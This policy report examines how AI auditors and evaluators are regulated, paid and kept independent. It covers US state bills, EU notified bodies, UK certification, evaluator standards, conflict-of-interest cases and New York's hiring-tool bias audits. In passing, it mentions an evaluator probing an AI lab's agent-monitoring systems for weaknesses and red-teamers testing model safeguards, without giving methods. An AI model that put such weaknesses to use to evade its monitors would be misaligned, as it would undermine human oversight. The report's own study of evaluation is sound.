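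A covered audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Hiring someone to check whether a bank's chatbot is rude to customers probably doesn't qualify. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an auditor who checks the controls in that framework is arguably doing a covered audit, even if the developer hired the auditor because of the White House accord. An evaluator who only tests what a model knows about biology may not be doing one.

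The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and reach conclusions free of the client's control. It must also draw up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements in its reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses.

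No company has to hire an IVO. A developer might want one anyway, because if someone sues the developer over harm from its model, it can tell the court that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law. The court may consider this but is not bound by it.

The summer version of the bill was more ambitious. It would have created a seven-member commission to set two levels of safety standard, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge AI in medicine, banking, transport and every other field. The objection was fair. The final law replaces the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups will have more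 expertise than seven commissioners, but some of their members will work for companies that the auditors examine.

### Virginia's study

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797, as published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs. The commission must consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the risks, how well the current methods work and what a scheme would cost. It will study licensing, and which agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. The act does not instruct the commission to recommend licensing for auditors, although supporters sometimes describe it that way.

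The report was due on 1 November 2026. Its recommendations are not yet clear, and the bill that the Transparency Coalition expects in early 2027 depends on them.

### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for assessors, but the assessors' job is narrow. They are called notified bodies, and are organisations that a member state has authorised to check products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design such systems or advise on them. It also needs enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. The national authority can suspend or withdraw its status.

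Unlike the White House accord, the Act also has a useful rule that a notified body must have enough expertise of its own to judge the work it subcontracts. Under such a rule, an accountancy firm that hired a biologist to test a frontier model would have to employ somebody who could tell whether the biologist had done the job well.

But few companies will need a notified body for AI. Those that sell hiring tools or credit models can assess their own systems. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, but a company can usually avoid an outside assessment there by following the EU's harmonised standards in full. If AI is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, the same check will cover the AI. Notified bodies have no role in assessing frontier models as such.

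The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, also delayed parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most states were behind schedule in choosing the authorities that designate these bodies.

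### Why Britain started with people

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use (such as a method for measuring bias), or accrediting whole firms. In September 2025 it chose to start with practitioners.

It chose to certify people mostly because the other two options, certifying methods and accrediting firms, were not ready. Assurance firms combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would be weak evidence of the quality of the whole job, and a firm that improved the method might have to get it certified again. Accreditation needs a standard to assess firms against, and a standard that suits both a consultant who reviews policies and an engineer who attacks models is hard to write. By contrast, Britain already has professional bodies that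 know how to certify people. A small firm could also win customers by employing a certified auditor, without paying for its own accreditation.

This order is reasonable, but the government weakened the case for it by admitting that nobody knows exactly which mix of skills an assurance professional needs. Certifying people therefore has some of the same problem as certifying methods. It also places no requirements on the auditor's employer. A well-qualified auditor can still do a bad audit if the employer allows only three days for it, and only a rule for firms, like the one on audit time in ISO/IEC 42006, addresses that.

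The AI Assurance Consortium, launched in June 2026, has a year to write the code of ethics and the list of skills that the government planned. It must also map the information that assessors need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The map may be the most useful of the three. If a bias auditor can point to an agreed list that includes training data, a client will find it harder to call a request for that data unusual.

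BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium, and techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads its industry advisory group. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and was pleased to find its recommendations throughout the government's plan. BCS has the right experience, but it also awards professional qualifications and might well run any certification scheme that follows. Someone on the consortium should be willing to ask whether registration works.

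The first year ends in June 2027. It is not yet clear how much the consortium has finished or whether the new government has kept up the work. The plan is a policy paper, so the government has no legal duty to continue it.

### The evaluators' own rules

Frontier evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluators, planned to release a standard called AEF-1 at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it meets five main parts of the standard.

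The first is about access and resources. SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with its tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in its public report.

SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover the cost of some assessments. To limit conflicts of interest, it never accepts terms that depend on the result, discloses whether it was paid, and does not let developers control its research.

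Under the third part, independence of analysis, the evaluator chooses its own methods and controls the conclusions of its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. The fourth part, transparency, requires enough detail for a reader to interpret the results. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and which model versions it had access to and for how long.

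The fifth part deals with sensitive information. An evaluator may withhold details that could help someone make a weapon or that reveal a company's protected technology. SecureBio says developers have no authority to remove results merely because they are unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions, though they have to trust its judgement of what counts as material.

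SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. It keeps some test questions completely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on the questions it shares. A model that gets 90% of the shared questions right but only 60% of the private ones has probably seen the shared ones, or something close to them, in training. SecureBio also publishes corrections, which more assessors should do.

These are good rules, and in places stricter than California's. AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the client, whereas SecureBio publishes its reports when disclosure is appropriate. But none of the five parts covers competence, so an evaluator with full access, no conflicts and a well-documented method could still be bad at biology. SecureBio is also describing its own compliance, and readers can't verify all of it. They can check whether the report lists the model's settings,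 but not whether the developer pressed for changes before publication.

The history of accounting gives some reason to worry about leaving evaluators to check each other's work. Before 2002, large American accountancy firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen's quality controls a favourable review just as the Enron scandal was destroying Andersen. Frontier evaluators are a smaller group, and many of them know each other.

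### An inspector for AI auditors

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the board before it audits a company listed in America. Inspectors make annual visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients, and visit most of the others at least once every three years. They pick audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers and question the audit team. The board can fine a firm, bar a partner or cancel a registration.

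One proposal would create a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to inspect their work, repeat some of their audits and withdraw their credentials. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. Inspectors would open the file and ask who wrote the questions, how long the team tried to get past the safeguards and what the biologist thought of the answers. They could then have another team repeat part of the test on the same version of the model. If the second team got far more help from the model, the inspectors would need to find out whether the first had less access, time or skill.

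PCAOB inspectors mostly review the auditor's work rather than repeat the audit. Repeating an audit should be easier in AI, where a second team can rerun a test on a saved model, but the developer has to keep that version and give the team access to it. California's ten-year retention rule for auditors' records would preserve the first team's notes but not the model.

Repeat audits would also make carelessness riskier for auditors. If the body repeated one audit in ten and caught 80% of the bad ones it repeated, a single bad audit would have an 8% chance of discovery. An auditor who did ten bad audits would have about a 57% chance of getting caught at least once. Because there are few frontier labs, the body could look at every frontier audit and repeat the most important tests in each. It would have to sample audits of hiring tools and customer-service agents.

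In June 2026, two members of the US House, one from each party, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act that includes part of this idea. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, set their qualifications, review their audit results and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year. The summary doesn't mention repeat audits, so the centre might see only what the auditors chose to report.

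| Scheme | Must auditors join? | Competence check before they start | Later check on their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes | Assessors watch real audits |
| AB 1405 register | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | No | Possible investigation after a complaint |
| SB 813 status | No | Yes, with criteria due by 2028 | Yearly report on methods; suspension procedures to come |
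| EU notified bodies | Yes, to do the outside checks the Act requires | Yes | Monitoring by the national authority |
| AEF-1 | No | None in the five parts described | Readers can examine public reports |
| PCAOB-style body | Yes | Yes | Inspections and repeat audits |

### Is it too early to license anyone?

Licensing could lock in weak methods. For example, a regulator might approve auditors in 2028 who use a certain set of biology questions. Two years later, the questions might be uninformative because every model does well on them, but a dozen firms would have trained their staff on them and would want to keep using them. An evaluator with a better test would have to persuade the regulator before selling it. SB 813 reduces this danger by letting applicants propose their own methods and requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly. Dropping the two levels of state safety standard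 probably helped too.

Licensing may also favour established firms. Accountants have their exemption in California, and established certifiers were the first to apply to UKAS. Fees could be a problem for smaller firms. In August 2025 the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. If 100 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A Big Four firm could easily afford this, but a five-person start-up might have to close. These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the final version may cost less and the law doesn't require the agency to recover the full cost from fees.

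Waiting also has drawbacks. Business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because, they said, the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper framework for auditors' conduct, but waiting won't create one. Meanwhile, the large firms would get much of the work anyway, because customers recognise their names. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn what outside testing should look like was to build a prototype and collect evidence. Anthropic has an interest in how strict the testing is, but its argument is sound and favours a scheme that starts small and is easy to change.

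The other objection is that a register with no competence test shows only that an auditor exists. This objection applies to AB 1405. A person with a website and a 500-word description can apply, and must then display a registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. Many customers will take the number as a mark of quality. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but it appears on the agency's website, not on the advertisement.

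Registration shows who is selling audits and what methods they claim to use, and the agency can strike off an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to put things right. But the agency is set up to investigate when someone complains. A company with a favourable report has no reason to complain about it, and the public may never see the report. The most likely source of a complaint is an employee of the auditor, so the clause that forbids auditors to retaliate against employees who report misconduct may prove to be the most valuable in the law.

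Both objections apply much more strongly to licensing methods than to licensing conduct. Whichever benchmark turns out to be best, an auditor should disclose what it did not test, keep its records and stay out of audits of its own work. Regulators could enforce those rules now. To test competence, they could replace the exam with a practical trial in which applicants examine a system where the regulator has planted faults. A licence could expire after two years, and the renewal trial would use newer faults.

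Planting the faults and judging the results for frontier models would require people with skills that METR already struggles to hire for. An oversight body would have to hire many of its inspectors from the labs and the evaluators, and would then need its own rule about who may inspect a former employer.

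## Do payment and access from the client bend the findings?

An AI lab that dislikes its outside assessor can usually choose another one next year. It can also give the assessor less access or offer the lead evaluator a job. Assessors know this and may write more favorable reports as a result. This has happened in at least one other industry. Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat made up pollution readings for the factories that paid them. They did this far less often once someone else paid them and checked their work. In AI, plenty of evidence shows that assessors depend on the companies they assess, but there seems to be no well-documented case of this changing a finding. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that findings are unaffected, because outsiders rarely see the first draft of a report.

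### How the evaluators are paid

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts significant free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its evaluations and research. If a lab withdrew this access, METR would have to pay a large bill or do less work. Refusing fees also makes it harder for METR to outbid the labs for staff. Barnes has said that METR needs people the labs also want to hire because the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

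Donors can have interests too. One of METR's funders is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This is a much weaker link than Anthropic paying for a report, and Tallinn was warning about AI risk long before Anthropic existed. Still, readers of METR's reports on Anthropic might want to know about it.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) asks clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

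Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic by attacking them, does not seem to disclose how much of its income comes from each lab. Sequoia Capital, which co-led Irregular's $80 million funding round in 2025, has also invested in OpenAI, so one of Irregular's owners gains when OpenAI does well.

### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute over money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. No earlier model had scored more than about 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

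Epoch AI later set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them did not know. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

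Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders could not check this. The 50 private solutions were a better safeguard, though Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the terms. The set was also small. A model with a true score of 25% would usually score between 13% and 37% on 50 problems, so the set could expose gross cheating but not a modest advantage.

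Payment doesn't seem to have silenced Epoch AI. In April 2025 it tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported for its December model. The difference does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the December model was a different version and may have had more computing power. Epoch AI published the result even though it embarrassed its sponsor, and OpenAI kept hiring it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The harm in this case came mainly from secrecy, and from letting a company own the answers to a test its models would take.

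Epoch AI also works for Google DeepMind and has evaluated models for xAI, which makes it less dependent on any one AI company. It depends much more on Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has given about $48 million, more than nine-tenths of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. A funder of that size could influence what Epoch AI studies without asking it to change a result.

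### Dependence without a fee

For an assessor who has already been paid, the main risk of writing a harsh report is losing future work. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that banning fees tied to the result is not enough. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and largely control the terms, so an evaluator may worry about losing access as well as income.

Access is harder to replace than payment. An evaluator can raise money elsewhere, but only OpenAI can offer an early look at OpenAI's models. Labs could once demand a lot in return for access. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, when METR first worked on GPT-4 and Claude, its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR sensibly asked people not to say that it had audited either model.

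Assessors can also find themselves reviewing their own ideas. Desai's example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it later examines is the clearest case. METR is already in a milder version of this position. It prototyped the approach in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as tests show its models becoming more capable, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. METR now helps judge how well those companies manage risk. It can catch a company that breaks its own policy, but it may be slower than an outside assessor to notice flaws in the approach itself.

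People also move between assessing AI developers and working for them or selling to them. Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 and co-founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI developers. There is no sign that his plans affected his work at Epoch AI. But an assessor who might later want to work for a lab or sell to it has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

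An evaluator's shares in a lab can matter more than their salary. If an evaluator who used to work at a lab still owns $2 million of its stock, a harsh report that delayed a release and lowered the stock by 5% would cost them $100,000. Many of the best experts are former lab employees who still own stock, and they could not always sell it quickly because several labs have long been private companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This concession to the shortage of experts makes sense for someone who checks one narrow technical point, but not for a biologist whose opinion decides whether a model is dangerous. Epoch AI invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, on the grounds that gains would give it more money when its work matters most, which is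 a reasonable strategy for a forecaster but awkward for an assessor.

Finally, a company can buy an assessor or a stake in one. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which sells training data and also publishes rankings of models from Meta and its rivals. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Security companies have bought testing vendors too. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, for example, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. A security company has less reason to favour a particular lab, but it may want the tests to find problems that its other products fix.

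### What happened when someone else paid

The strongest evidence that payment bends findings comes from a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and waste water. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants paid only about 24,000 for an audit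 on average, and some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

The researchers randomly placed about half of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

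Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect checks. The auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the colleges found levels above it at 59%. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

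| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

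About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the highest values, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

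Because the researchers tested the four changes together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the changes would work separately. Auditors paid from a central fund could still win business by being lenient if the plant chose them, and a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

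Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in the choice, and the plant pays a fixed price.

### Two ways Enron captured its auditor

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows how a client can capture an auditor through the prospect of future income. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and one noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. If Andersen had forced Enron to correct its accounts, it would have risked both the audit fee and the larger fees for its other work.

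Andersen's own advice to Enron could also bias its audit. It charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on deals with the off-balance-sheet partnerships that later helped to bring the company down, and then audited accounts that relied on those deals. To object, the auditors would have had to criticise their colleagues' work, which would be awkward even if they did not care about fees.

Accenture may be exposed to both routes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators and sets a rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But the two companies had announced a business partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. An Accenture evaluator who found a serious fault in Claude would make it harder for colleagues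 to sell services built on it. Anthropic would presumably reply that it provides only a tiny share of Accenture's income, but the $52 million Enron paid Andersen was also less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion.

### Six clients are too few

Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. If an evaluator worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each paid it $1 million a year, each would provide about 17% of its fees, which is above both thresholds. The evaluator would need about $670,000 a year from other customers to bring each company's share down to 15%, and $4 million to bring it down to 10%. If only three of the six hired it and it had no other customers, each would provide a third of its fees.

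Brundage and colleagues consider a higher limit for frontier AI. Evaluators could instead take on ordinary business clients. But in the example, an evaluator would have to earn 40% of its fees outside the labs to meet the 10% limit, and its scarce experts would spend much of their time testing customer-service agents.

A large accountancy firm can easily meet either limit, but Andersen would have too. A firm-wide limit does not account for a partner whose bonus depends on one client, so the limit should also apply to the people who sign the report. It also does not account for dependence on access. METR receives no fees from labs, but it would have very little to evaluate if they stopped cooperating.

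### How much of this carries over to AI?

Gujarat already had many of the protections that people now propose for AI auditors, such as required qualifications, limits on how long a firm could keep a client, and possible loss of a licence. Its auditors still lied while the plants chose and paid them and nobody repeated their work. This suggests that credentials or a register may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest.

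The Gujarat rules would suit ordinary AI best. New York City, for example, could assign the auditors who check hiring tools for bias, fix their fee and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results from the same data. The rules would suit these audits because there are many employers and the calculations are simple enough that two honest auditors should agree.

Frontier models differ from factory chimneys in that two honest teams can disagree about what a model can do because one was better at drawing out its abilities. If a pooled fund paid evaluators more for matching each other, as Gujarat did, they would have a reason to run the same standard tests, and a team that found something new would earn less. Random assignment also requires several qualified assessors. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, any of which could measure dust in a chimney. If only two evaluators can do a serious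 biological assessment, a lab would get its favourite half the time.

Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the study, it had cut off power or water to about one in ten of the plants. Under the White House accord, a company faces no penalty for a bad report, so better audits might not improve the company's behavior.

AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors in their motives. Many joined the field because they worry about AI, and some took large pay cuts to do so, which makes them harder to influence with money. But a non-profit whose donors fear catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a dull one, so ending the labs' funding of evaluations would not make evaluators neutral.

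### Evaluators with desks inside the lab

Placing outside evaluators inside AI labs would give them much better access but make their independence harder to protect. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give a team of outsiders the kind of continuing access that employees have. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law.

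By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio was also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face was in early talks. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of that information would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

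There is already some evidence that working closely with a client helps. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. An evaluator with only the public version of Claude could not have done this. An embedded evaluator can also hear news in casual conversation with the client's staff.

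But socialising with a client's staff can also make auditors less critical, even without a bribe. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and enjoy it, and that the people they should criticise become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, the law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen's history supports them. Its auditors had offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

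Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some regulators place supervisors inside banks. Those supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot replace them. Even so, when the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its work after the 2008 financial crisis, he found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. An evaluator at Anthropic has less protection than those supervisors had, because the access described in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) depends on the company's own promise.

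The sharpest disagreement is about publication. Anthropic keeps the right to remove material that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, though Amodei says it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which starts by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He goes too far, because nobody should publish instructions for getting past a biological safeguard. Edwards objected more persuasively that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial. "Proprietary" could cover almost anything about how a lab trains its models. Brundage and colleagues describe a partial answer, in which METR once read the full version of a lab's safety document and told the public whether the cuts were reasonable. Anthropic could agree to let its evaluators say publicly whether each cut to their own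 reports was reasonable.

Embedding seems worth the risk, because an independent evaluator who never learns about a problem can't report it. The risk would be smaller if embedded evaluators only gathered evidence and colleagues who had never worked at the lab wrote the conclusions. Evaluators could also move to a different lab every year or so. Both rules would be hard on a group as small as METR, which would lose much of what each person had learned about a lab's systems. Evaluators who moved would also know their previous lab's secrets, so the labs would want strict confidentiality terms.

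### What would the remedies cost?

A pooled fund would stop each lab from paying its own assessor directly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic frontier audit would cost up to $600,000, so six audits a year would cost up to $3.6 million, which the largest labs could easily afford. It is harder to decide who should control the fund. If an industry body run by the labs chose the auditors and set the fees, evaluators would have to please all six companies instead of one. A public agency would be more independent, but could be slow and might hire whoever was cheapest. Insurers or large business customers could pay instead, though they care mainly about their own losses. Brundage and colleagues called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, but did not recommend a particular one because there was so little evidence. In December, the six companies were still due to hire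 their own auditors.

Assignment by a third party would do more than a pooled fund to stop labs from choosing a lenient assessor. Anthropic has proposed a version of this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's framework would require the developers it covers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would include a system for rating and assigning evaluators. But paying an evaluator creates a financial tie, so the rule needs either someone else to pay or a list of ties that don't count. Assignment can also send a team of cyber specialists to a lab whose main danger is biological. A good system would choose at random only among evaluators qualified for the particular risk, though for now there might be only one.

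Disclosing fees is the easiest remedy. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins. This would have prevented most of Epoch AI's trouble, since the mathematicians could have decided whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI. Disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, though, and readers may not know how to interpret it. If a report discloses that the developer paid the assessor $400,000, readers still have to guess how much the payment softened the findings. A more useful disclosure would give the share of the assessor's income that comes from the developer, along with any free computing or model use.

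A cooling-off period keeps people from assessing a recent employer, or from joining a company they have just assessed. Brundage and colleagues favour both kinds, but accept that long ones could exclude too many experts. They suggest that recent lab employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task instead of leading an audit. Another option is to let a former Anthropic engineer assess Google for the first year, if they have sold any Anthropic shares. Keeping the shares would give them a reason to be too harsh on Google. Barring evaluators from joining a client after an audit would make recruitment harder still, because some people take evaluation jobs partly as a route into a lab. Evaluation organisations might have to pay them during the waiting period.

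Standard contracts would mostly protect access and publication. Today each lab negotiates its own terms, usually in secret, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release. A common contract could set the minimum access, give the evaluator the right to publish and list the grounds on which a lab may remove text. The AI Evaluator Forum has recommended a baseline, and its AEF-1 standard covers similar terms. Labs may treat the minimum as all they need to offer, and a contract written for a biology test may not suit an evaluator who spends six months inside a company. No contract can force a lab to renew, but it could require a lab to explain why it dropped an evaluator, for example if it dropped METR after a harsh report. This requirement could follow the American rule that a listed company that changes its auditor must say so publicly within four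 business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts.

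## How good have audits of ordinary AI systems been?

Most of the evidence on audits of ordinary AI systems comes from New York City, which has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The published audits include some plainly bad work, such as an analysis of randomly generated scores. But the law requires audits to cover so little that a flawless one can miss serious discrimination, and it lets employers decide whether they need an audit. Many of the failures researchers have found are therefore poor evidence about auditors' skill.

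### What New York's law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to help an employer screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. The employer must hire an independent auditor each year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

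The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool in different ways, and only one would need an audit.

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's law on these tools, states that the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The agency does not approve auditors or test their skill, and the client usually chooses and pays them. An employer that gets a bad result can keep using the tool under this law, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

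### How to calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 400 white people and 200 Black people apply for jobs at a bank, and the tool passes 200 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants to a recruiter. The selection rates are 50% and 30%. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6.

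American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may be discriminating. The bank's tool would have reached 0.8 if it had passed 80 Black applicants instead of 60. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

The auditor does the same calculation for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

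The arithmetic is simple enough for software to do. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their audit firm, Eticas, built for this. Their difficulties included deciding what data to require, choosing which groups to cover and checking whether the data was reliable.

### What the ratio can't reveal

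A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, given enough applicants, but would be useless to the employer. A ratio of 0.6 doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in qualifications that matter for the job.

Comparing scores to the median can also hide a large gap. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no gap. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, then 9% of the men and 1% of the women get interviews. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.11, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

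Local Law 144 audits also don't cover age or disability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case about software that automatically rejected older applicants. The same software could have had excellent ratios for sex and race in one of these audits.

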